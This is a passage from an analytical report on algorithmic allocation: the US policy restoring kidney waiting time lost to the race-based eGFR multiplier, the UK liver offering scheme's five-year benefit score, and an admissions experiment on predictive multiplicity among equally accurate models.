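This rule-level correction applied only to the future. A patient whose waiting time had started two years late would have stayed two years behind. The network's board approved a second rule on 5 December 2022 to address this. It took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave hospitals until 3 January 2024 to comply, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Some later accounts misdate the rule. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, for example,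 dates its announcement to December 2023.

The first draft let hospitals choose whether to take part. The committees that wrote it expected large hospitals to object to the workload. Instead, the most common response to the public consultation was that the search should be compulsory, since otherwise patients' credit would depend on whether their hospital had volunteered. The committees made it compulsory and also required hospitals to write to every kidney candidate before and after the search.

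To get time back for a patient, a hospital has to find an old test on which the eGFR was above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. Poff gives the example of a patient whose result drops from 22 to 19 when the multiplier is removed. That patient qualifies, and their waiting time is counted from the date of the test. A patient whose only available test goes from 14 to 11 does not qualify, because 14 was already low enough. Old laboratory reports that printed both results were very useful, since they showed the eGFR without the multiplier. Where a laboratory had printed only one figure, the hospital could calculate the other.

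The committees considered giving every affected patient the same amount of time but decided against it because individual losses varied so much. The method they chose is still inexact, although Poff writes that it provides the exact amount of time a patient would otherwise have received. Normally, time with a low eGFR counts only after registration. A white patient who reached 20 in 2019, registered in 2021 and was not on dialysis gets no credit for the two years in between, while a Black patient with a qualifying test from 2019 and the same registration date does. This makes sense if the multiplier delayed the referral, as it often will have, but some of these patients would have registered late anyway and so get too much time. Others get too little, because patients may go many months between blood tests and the earliest qualifying result can be much later than the day they reached the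 threshold.

The network also had to decide how closely to check the hospitals. Members of the working group at first wanted each hospital to submit a full list of its Black candidates, showing who qualified. That would have required a new data collection and another public consultation, so the committees settled for a signed statement from each hospital that it had done the required work. This allowed the repair to start sooner, but left the network without a list it could use to distinguish patients who didn't qualify from patients whose hospital had not checked thoroughly.

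Halfway through the year, hospitals had completed 6,103 corrections, and 12 of the 232 active programmes had sent in their statements (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

### Why most Black candidates got nothing back

By June 2025, 21,119 patients had regained waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the middle half of patients gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years. One patient regained 21.2 years. Waits for a kidney average three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, so the median gain was a large part of a normal wait.

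Rohan Khazanchi, the doctor who led the national evaluation of the policy, told the newspaper he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received any time. Dividing 21,119 by the 56,344 Black candidates in his study gives 37%, so the lower figure must use a different total. Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* that a separate analysis by Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings had been modified in about the first year.

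Many of the others had probably lost no time that the rule could restore. Some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis, and they may never have had a blood test while their score was near 20. Others had lost time but could not prove it. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients on the list at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago.

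| Outcome of the search | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received time back | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record found | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

Obayemi and colleagues go too far in calling all 274 "eligible". The network had identified them as Black candidates on the list, and some of the 104 without records may have had no claim. Others may have had records that staff missed, because staff searched mainly in the hospital's own electronic files. A patient's old tests may be at a family doctor's office, an emergency department or a commercial laboratory. Other hospitals that published comparable figures had success rates of 26% and 54%. Their patients may have differed, or some hospitals may have searched much better than others.

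The requirement for proof also favoured patients with better access to care, who, as Schold points out, probably had more old results to find. Among patients the multiplier had delayed, those with the least medical care were the least likely to get their time back. The network could have reduced this problem by estimating a date for patients with incomplete records, for example from later tests and a typical rate of decline. But many of these estimates would have been wrong, and the network would have had to defend giving priority for a scarce organ based on a guess. Obayemi and colleagues suggest dedicated staff to help patients collect records from other clinics, which would avoid this difficulty.

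Hospitals still have to check every newly registered candidate. In 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed stricter rules for this check, after the committee that oversees hospitals' compliance had asked for clearer instructions. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that some programmes might not be telling patients whether they qualified. Telling them matters because a patient whose hospital found no record can look for one. Under the proposal, which went to the board that June, each hospital would have to record which sources it searches and what it found for each patient. It would also have to pass on the network's decision within ten business days. Hospitals objected most to notifying everyone registered since 4 January 2024, which they saw as a retrospective burden. The committee kept that requirement and gave hospitals a year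 to comply.

### What happened to transplant rates

Khazanchi and colleagues published their evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates a rate's trend before a policy begins and tests whether the rate jumps or its trend changes afterward. Their data covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025. HCPLive gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals.

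| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 56,344 | 124,970 |
| Change when the policy began, per 1,000 listings | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | not significant (−1.8 to 0.7) |
| Trend afterwards, per 1,000 listings per month | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

Both HCPLive and HealthDay (2026) give the change for other candidates as 0.6. The interval is centred just below −0.5, so the figure is probably missing a minus sign.

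Kidneys are scarce, and moving one person up the waiting list moves someone else down. L. Ebony Boulware, who co-wrote the history of the multiplier with two others, wrote in a commentary that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. The interval allows a rough check. Other candidates outnumber Black candidates by about 2.2 to one, so if every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone else, the rate for other candidates should have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000. That drop is just outside the interval, but one half that size would be well inside it. The study therefore gives good reason to think that other candidates did not lose a transplant for every one Black candidates gained, but it can't show that they lost none.

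A growing supply of kidneys probably reduced the effect on everyone else. Howell's figures show 24,435 kidney transplants in the year to July 2022 and 26,835 in the following year. With more kidneys available, a patient could move down the queue and still get a transplant no later than before.

The comparison between the two groups makes it unlikely that a general change, such as this growth in supply, explains the jump. It does less to rule out causes that mainly affected Black candidates at about the same time, most obviously the ban on race-based equations, which came into force in July 2022, in the middle of the only year of data from before the policy. The timing of the jump also doesn't quite fit the policy. Hospitals had made fewer than a third of the eventual corrections by July 2023, so the effect should have built up over the year. And a national rate doesn't show which patients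 got a kidney because of their credit. Of the patients with restored time, 7,484 had received a transplant by June 2025, but many would have had one by then anyway.

An earlier analysis, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), found a similar result using a different method. It compared outcomes for 166,099 candidates in the 14 months before and the 14 months after the policy, adjusting for age, diagnosis, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates and did not rise in the same way for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between the groups after the policy began.

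Both studies use data from the same national transplant system, and both involved people who worked on the policy. Martha Pavlakis, the senior author of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, chaired the network's kidney committee while hospitals were carrying out the search, and Kelley Poff, who prepared the board paper, co-wrote the earlier analysis. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by outsiders would be useful.

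### Did the effect fade?

HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that new data show transplant rates declining again. It cites the same *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, so this decline is the 0.10 per month in the table. Over the two and a half years to June 2025, this comes to about 3 transplants per 1,000 listings, more than half of the original jump.

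But on these estimates, the rate for other candidates fell just as fast. If the policy had been wearing off, the rate for Black candidates should have fallen faster. Something seems to have lowered the rate across the whole list, perhaps candidates joining faster than kidneys became available.

The effect should fade eventually, because the credit for lost time works only once and the patients it moved up the list will leave as they receive their kidneys. Pranav Garimella, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, a patient charity, describes the policy as repaying a historical debt, and says that getting onto the list at all remains the harder problem. The rule covers only people on a waiting list, so it does not help those who died or became too ill for a transplant before their hospital reviewed their file, or those whom no doctor referred because their score made them look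 too healthy.

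## The United Kingdom's liver offering scheme: regular monitoring and a contested time horizon

Since 20 March 2018, software has ranked most people who need a liver in the United Kingdom by how much extra life each could expect from the particular liver on offer. Their priority does not depend on how long they have waited, so giving back lost waiting time, as American hospitals did for kidney patients, would not help them. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs this National Liver Offering Scheme, regularly reports on the scheme's results and has corrected several faults. The most disputed feature, present from the start, is that the calculation counts only the next five years, so it gives no weight to the further decades that a young patient may gain.

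### How the score ranks patients

Previously, a hospital received the livers donated in its zone and usually gave each one to its sickest patient. The new scheme offers livers from brain-dead donors to named patients anywhere in the country. People whose liver has suddenly failed come first, and children have some priority. Most of the remaining livers go to adults with chronic liver disease or a cancer called hepatocellular carcinoma, in order of their Transplant Benefit Score.

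The software calculates a new score for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), it uses 16 patient characteristics, including age and several blood results, and six donor characteristics. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant with that liver. Each produces a curve showing the probability that the patient is still alive at each later date.

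NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from the launch, confirms that the score is the area between these curves over five years. If S₁(t) is the probability of being alive after t years with the liver and S₀(t) is the probability without it, then:

score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

This is the extra time the patient can expect to live during the next five years. Counted in days, it can't exceed 1,826.

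The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the score more simply, as the difference a transplant makes to a person's chance of being alive in five years. That would be a much cruder measure, because it would not distinguish a patient certain to die next month without a transplant from one certain to die in four years and eleven months. Neither has any chance of being alive in five years without one, but the area between the curves gives the first patient a far higher score.

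### What the five-year limit does

Suppose two patients are competing for one liver. These figures are invented.

| Years counted | Patient | Expected years with the liver | Expected years without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Younger | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Five | Older | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Twenty | Younger | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Twenty | Older | 9.0 | 1.7 | 7.3 |

The older patient gets the liver if the count stops at five years, and the younger one gets it if the count goes on to twenty.

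The limit also makes the score measure mainly need, though it was designed to combine need with benefit. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the model predicts roughly 4.5 years of survival for most groups. If nearly everyone does about equally well with a new liver, the ranking depends mostly on how soon each person would die without one.

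The median figures below, from modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, show how large the effect is. The two age groups were equally ill according to UKELD, the blood-test score that British hospitals used to rank patients before 2018.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
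| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions with a transplant differ by only 26 days, while those without one differ by 598 days. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to meet the minimum for joining the list would outscore many younger patients who were dangerously ill, according to a result quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations.

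The five-year limit can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gap in the table is in survival *without* a transplant. The waiting-list model predicts that an older person will die much sooner than a younger one with similar blood results. That may be partly true, but the model learned it from waiting-list records, which can't include how long transplanted patients would have lived without a transplant. If hospitals transplanted their sickest patients first, the records contain too little about what would have happened to those patients. Counting more years would not correct such an error.

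Counting survival over a longer period would not always favour the youngest either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not, over a longer period. The survival gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18–29, 6.4 for those aged 30–49, 6.3 for those aged 50–69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. It also stops measuring survival at a fixed point, which probably understates the gain for the youngest, and broad age groups are a poor guide to two people competing for the same liver. Still, the two middle groups gained almost the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with a score that gives patients over 60 nearly twice as much as those under 50.

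### Who gained and who lost

Before choosing the scheme, its designers simulated four ways of allocating livers to the 1,287 people who joined the list in 2013.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Total years lived |
|---|---|---|
| The system then in use | 93 | 4,581 |
| Greatest need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Greatest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

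Ranking by benefit did much better than the existing system but barely better than ranking by need, preventing the same number of deaths and adding 75 years of life, or 1.4%. The totals come to only about four years per patient, so the simulation itself probably stopped counting at around five years. If it did, the test used to select the scheme could not have shown how much the limit disadvantaged younger patients.

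*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer from the date they joined the list. Survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates on the list also evened out between age groups, which is an important point in the scheme's favour.

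Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so patients who joined in at least one period did no better than before. The pandemic may account for some of this. It is also unclear how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the same reform replaced regional allocation with a national list. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers.

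The improvement came with longer waits for younger patients. Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The gap therefore nearly quadrupled, but these figures do not show that young people's waits did. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling suggests that this is somewhat overstated, because younger patients could reach a competitive score, though many had to become dangerously ill first.

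A longer wait matters even if the patient survives it. The PSC Support statement describes a patient who waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide while on the list. The score counts days like these as life gained by waiting, the same as days in good health.

Some patients get a liver by another route. When a donor has died because their heart stopped, the nearest transplant centre receives the liver and its doctors choose the patient. PSC Support, a charity representing people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, calls these livers a lifeline in *NLOS* because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The doctors' discretion is rather like the override that Australia's aged care assessors lost, but the supply of these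 livers is small. Hospitals transplanted 309 of them in the year to March 2025, and 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of that period, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*.

### The case for stopping at five years

The designers stopped at five years because they had no data beyond that. Their main models used patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. When the working group recommended the scheme in November 2014, the most recent of those patients had less than three years of follow-up. Predicting twenty-year survival would have meant extrapolating far beyond the data, and an error in such a long forecast could lead the scheme to offer a liver to the wrong person.

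This was a good reason for caution in 2014, but it is weaker now, because by 2025 the earliest of those patients had joined the list 19 years before. Long-term records have the drawback of describing people who received older treatments. But a lack of data about the sixth year justifies uncertainty about survival in that year, and the score instead gives it no value.

Urgency is a better defence. In the invented example, with survival counted over twenty years, the older patient can expect to live about 20 months without a transplant and the younger one five years. If the older patient gets this liver and the younger one gets another next year, both may live. Giving this liver to the younger patient might add more years of life from it, but the older patient might die waiting. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service must prevent deaths on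 the waiting list. Krishna Menon, the president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change favouring one group will disadvantage another.

However, this argument holds for the younger patient only if her turn comes. Older patients keep joining the list, and many of them will rank above her. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, says that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some die.

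The urgency argument also fits poorly with what the scheme promised. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more life-years gained from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. If preventing deaths matters most, a simple ranking by need did equally well in the designers' own simulation and would have been much easier for patients to understand. If life-years matter too, there is no obvious reason to leave out most of the life-years a young person could gain.

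### What the monitoring caught

From the beginning, NHS Blood and Transplant planned a monitoring committee with a liver specialist, a transplant surgeon, a lay member and someone from a patient group. The plan also linked the committee to the Liver Advisory Group, which can change the rules. Hospitals update every adult patient's data at least every three months, and statisticians produce regular reports, such as NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Seventy-Eight Month Review*. Few of the systems described so far had anything comparable.

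The committee and its statisticians have dealt with real faults.

| Fault | In use from | Corrected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested software change that altered how many named patients appeared in the ranking | 11 September 2019 | 19 September 2019 | 8 days |
| Effect of being a hospital inpatient, after new estimates | 4 October 2022 | 23 May 2023 | 7½ months |
| Very low priority for patients with cancer | 20 March 2018 | 4 October 2022 | 4½ years |
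| Five-year limit | 20 March 2018 | Still in use in 2025 | More than 7 years |

The first fault was introduced unnoticed with an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes. The second arose from a judgement about the statistics. In the updated model for patients without cancer, being an inpatient was a statistically significant factor, but after the committee discussed it, the effect was set to zero in the score. Idaho's officials, by contrast, applied whatever their regression produced.

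The cancer fault was harder to find. The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different groups of people. Each model could look sensible on its own, yet changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could increase that patient's predicted survival. During the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) brought the problem to a wider medical audience in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, five months after NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the score. The patient organisations credit the monitoring for that update, though in April 2025 they were still asking whether the change had worked.

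A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the launch, so monitoring was not needed to discover it. The group explained that the limit would underestimate how much younger adults had to gain. Robodebt, too, was launched after a clear warning. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the patient group's objection, think the liver scheme's developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be.

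The reports that followed gave readers little basis for raising that warning again. The NHS Blood and Transplant review from October 2025 covers who joined the list, who received offers, and what had happened to patients up to two years after registration, but it follows patients for at most one year after a transplant. It counts the death of a young patient who could have lived another 30 years with a transplant the same as any other death, and a liver that keeps someone alive for 30 years the same as one that lasts two.

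The review records that the age mix of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly. But the scheme has no target for that mix, so statisticians have no basis for calling the change a fault. Similarly, the cancer problem looked like a malfunction because a group that was supposed to get livers was not getting them, whereas older patients rising up the list looked like the scheme working as intended. Monitoring a system against its own objective is a good way to find departures from that objective, but each successful report can make a questionable objective look better.

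### Complaints, a review and a slow redesign

Much of the pressure to reconsider the objective came from outside the committee. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the 2023 letter. By changing the inputs, she could see how the score treated someone her age without needing to understand the equations. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she also discovered that doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal against it.

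NHS Blood and Transplant then formally reviewed the whole scheme, including its goals. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and families to complete a survey that March. The accompanying explanation set out the arguments for and against ranking by need, by survival after the transplant and by benefit. The public was therefore consulted on a choice that the monitoring reports had treated as settled.

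The seven patient organisations responded in April. They asked for more weight on years gained after the fifth, a review of how the score uses age, and some consideration of quality of life. They also wanted independent experts to review the calculation, and they wanted NHS Blood and Transplant to publish it in a form patients could follow.

The draft recommendations, as PSC Support described them in September 2025, go further than adjusting the limit. The reviewers proposed a score based on need that would include measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and said age should not enter it as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would get extra points, individuals could appeal against their priority, and anyone involved could use a calculator to work out a score.

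A need-based score would not automatically help younger patients. In the invented example, the older patient would still come first, because that patient would die sooner without a transplant. The recommendation on age is therefore at least as important. The American and continental European scores examined in the Edinburgh modelling don't favour older patients, so a need-based score can avoid the present gap. Narayanan and colleagues are wary of just removing age, since leaving out a sensitive characteristic often fails to make a prediction fairer. If age does predict an earlier death, ignoring it would also mean that more older patients die waiting. The reviewers' wording leaves room for a compromise, because it refers to an "unadjusted" variable and so doesn't rule out every use of age.

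According to the draft, some changes that the Liver Advisory Group or its working groups had already agreed were still not implemented after more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the numbers in its equations in 2022 and set one of them to zero in 2023, but changing the structure of the scheme evidently takes much longer. PSC Support called for better IT systems as part of the redesign.

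The review was complete by the end of 2025 and was moving into implementation, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Douglas Thorburn, who led the review, had co-written Allen and colleagues' paper defending the scheme's results. Ian Rowe, who is leading the implementation with Lisa Mumford, had co-written the letter criticising the scheme's output. Until the new scheme is running and has proved fair, PSC Support wants hospitals to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, so that doctors can keep helping patients whom the current score leaves waiting.

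## An experiment in university admissions: does the choice between equally accurate models change decisions?

Doctors cannot override the United Kingdom's liver score, so a flaw in the score directly affects the ranking. Many other systems show a score to a trained person who makes the final decision, partly in the hope that this person will not act on the software's mistakes. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested that hope at a highly selective American university. They built two prediction models that were about equally accurate overall but gave most applicants different scores, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

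### Why equally accurate models disagree about individuals

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Each might misjudge 100 people out of 1,000, with no one misjudged by both. This is called predictive multiplicity, and Creel and Hellman wanted firms to make use of it by choosing among such models at random.

Equally accurate models can differ because developers make many choices that their data don't settle. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and distinguishes choices that developers make for a known effect, choices they copy from common practice, and choices that are arbitrary. The clearest arbitrary choice is the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training, such as the order in which the software goes through the records. Developers have no reason to prefer a seed of 7 to a seed of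 8. The choice of sample also matters, since a model trained on one year of records will differ from a model trained on two. Including or dropping a feature, which is a fact about a person that the model uses, also changes the model.

Developers who vary only the random seed can get a false impression of stability. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) used 2,779 job applications to Canadian companies and found less disagreement between models when only the seed changed than when the features and training settings changed too. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic dataset in which half the cases were coin tosses. Ten thousand models trained on one fixed sample still agreed about many of these cases. Just 200 models, each trained on a random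 resample of the same records, gave a much more accurate picture.

### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose a developer has a model ready to use and a set of rival models whose error rates are at most slightly higher. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures for this situation. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result changes under at least one rival. Discrepancy is the largest share whose result changes if the developer switches to any single rival.

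ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here h₀ is the model in use, h is a rival, n is the number of people, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two models give person i different results and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity can include changes made by different rivals for different people, whereas discrepancy includes only changes made by a single rival.

In Marx and colleagues' example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Four models each misclassify a different group and classify everyone else correctly, so all are 75% accurate. Switching from one model to another changes the results of 50 people, the 25 that the old model misclassified and the 25 that the new one misclassifies, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because each person's result would change under at least one switch.

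They then predicted who would be arrested again, using records of 5,380 American defendants that journalists had collected to study a risk score called COMPAS. When competing models were allowed an error rate up to one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity can also differ between racial groups. In a related dataset on violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

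Neither measure shows how evenly the models split over a particular person. If one model in 1,000 dissents, that person counts towards ambiguity just as much as someone over whom the models divide equally. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, deal with this by training B models on resampled data and counting how many give the person a no (B₀) and how many a yes (B₁):

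self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is the probability that two different models, picked at random from the B models, agree about the person. If 60 of 100 models output yes and 40 output no, it is 1 − 4,800/9,900, or about 0.52. An even split gives 0.49, so a 60–40 majority is only slightly more consistent. About 86 of the 100 models must agree for self-consistency to reach 0.75. Using a common type of model on the COMPAS data, Cooper and colleagues found that self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the people and roughly 0.5 for nearly a quarter.

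In other prediction tasks, decisions depend less on which model is chosen. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built many similarly accurate alternatives and found that these agreed with each other much more than in the theoretical worst case. They considered only simple points systems in which rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score, and such restrictions may have limited how much the models could differ.

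### Two scores for the same applicant

The university in the admissions experiment had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, so an older scoring tool that relied on them was no longer useful. Applications were also rising. The admissions office wanted a replacement to help officers decide which files to read early and avoid overlooking strong candidates. It also wanted to know how much the score would influence its staff.

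Lee and colleagues trained both models on the university's past decisions to predict admission. Model 1 used data from the 2020–21 cycle, and Model 2 used data from that cycle and the one before. Model 2 did slightly better in validation on early applicants from the 2021–22 cycle, ranking a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Model 1. But Model 2's older data might have been a poor guide to the coming year, so the researchers had no clear reason to prefer either model.

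The trial covered 19,545 applications in the regular round of the 2022 admissions cycle. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, each given to a tenth of applicants, and did not know which model had produced it. No score admitted or eliminated anyone automatically. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, but the models had no access to the letters.

The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. For each applicant whose scores differed, chance decided whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a score known to be too low.

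The table gives how much showing the higher score changes an applicant's chance of admission. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Applicants | Number | Effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | +0.29 | −0.65 to 1.23 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | +0.56 | −0.34 to 1.46 |
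| All whose scores differed | 14,305 | +0.42 | −0.23 to 1.07 |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score shown to officers had little effect on their decisions, and note that the data rule out an average effect much above one percentage point.

One percentage point is a lot at this university, though. It admitted about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an effect at the top of the interval would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

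The average also includes 6,375 people whose two scores were only one point apart, and few officers would treat a 6 very differently from a 7. If officers do follow the score, the effect should appear mainly where the gap was wider. Lee and colleagues checked this and reported effects that changed direction from one size of gap to the next. However, the signs are reversed in the half of that breakdown where Model 1 gave the higher score. For example, when Model 1's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 1.6% of those whose officers saw the lower one, but the paper lists this as a negative effect.

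With the signs corrected, the published figures for gaps of two to six points average +1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9. That would raise the chance of admission from about 3.1% to 4.2%. This grouping was chosen after the results were known, and the effect at a gap of five points is still in the wrong direction, so the average doesn't establish that officers followed the score. But it makes the null result less certain than the paper suggests, and the experiment would be worth repeating with wide gaps as the planned comparison.

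### How far human review filters out arbitrary scores

Even if the null result holds, it could mean either that officers paid little attention to the score or that they used it but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two. If officers ignored the score, the university was protected from arbitrary modelling choices only because it got little benefit from the model.

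The conditions were also favourable, because officers had information that the models lacked, experience in using it, and full authority to disagree. Australia's aged care assessors no longer had that authority. Staff at the Dutch student finance agency had discretion, but their use of it widened the disparity in the risk score. Lee and colleagues cite similarly mixed evidence from elsewhere. In Allegheny County, child-welfare call screeners reduced a racial gap from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%. In Kentucky, judges more often replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones when the defendant was Black.

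The trial compared two models trained on the same university's decisions. If those decisions had undervalued some kind of applicant, both models could have scored those applicants too low, and randomising between the models would not have revealed it. Human review may therefore reduce the effect of a random seed without correcting an error that every version of the model shares.

### Fairness corrections that add arbitrariness

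Developers who want to reduce a disparity between groups often plot each candidate model's accuracy against its disparity and pick one that does well on both. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a plot can hide a large increase in arbitrariness.

In one experiment, Long and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seeds to predict how well American high-school students would do. The models mostly agreed. The researchers then applied a standard fairness correction to each one. This reduced the disparity and lowered accuracy slightly, and the corrected models still had similar accuracy and disparity to one another. But for about 20% of the students, the prediction now depended so heavily on the seed that it was comparable to a coin flip. In data on Brazilian university entrance exams, corrections cut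 the disparity measure from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the correction methods made scores much less stable for half of the people.

Long and colleagues explain how a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between equally accurate models, although one would expect it to reduce disagreement by leaving fewer acceptable models. Their example is a model that decides by a single cut-off score. Without the requirement, one cut-off makes the fewest mistakes. The requirement rules it out, and the best remaining options are two cut-offs, one on either side of it, that are equally accurate and equally fair. The decision for anyone whose score lies between them depends on which one the developer happens to choose.

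This doesn't happen with every correction. Another method that Long and colleagues tried produced models that gave the same decision for 90% of people. Some corrections may also be unnecessary. When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, most of the disparities between groups in common research datasets nearly disappeared. This suggests that a developer who examines only one model may be correcting a disparity that arose by chance in its training.

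### What agencies can do about it

The obvious remedy is to train many models and average their scores. Long and colleagues prove that two such averages become exponentially less likely to differ noticeably as the number of models grows. In their experiments, averaging 17 models on the school data and 30 on the exam data returned the variation to its level before the fairness correction. But averaging does little for a person on whom the models are almost evenly split. If 51 models out of 100 favour an applicant, she is accepted, though she might have been rejected with a different hundred. A much larger batch would settle on one answer, but such a thin majority would be a weak reason for it. Singh and Castillo add that a combination of many models is harder to interpret, which matters when a prisoner wants to know why he is classed as high risk. Training dozens of copies of a large model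 may also cost too much.

Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when self-consistency falls below a chosen level, so that a person can decide instead. On a standard dataset for predicting income, single models were wrong about 17% of the time. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the error rate fell to 8% among the people the system still classified and was close to 40% among those it set aside.

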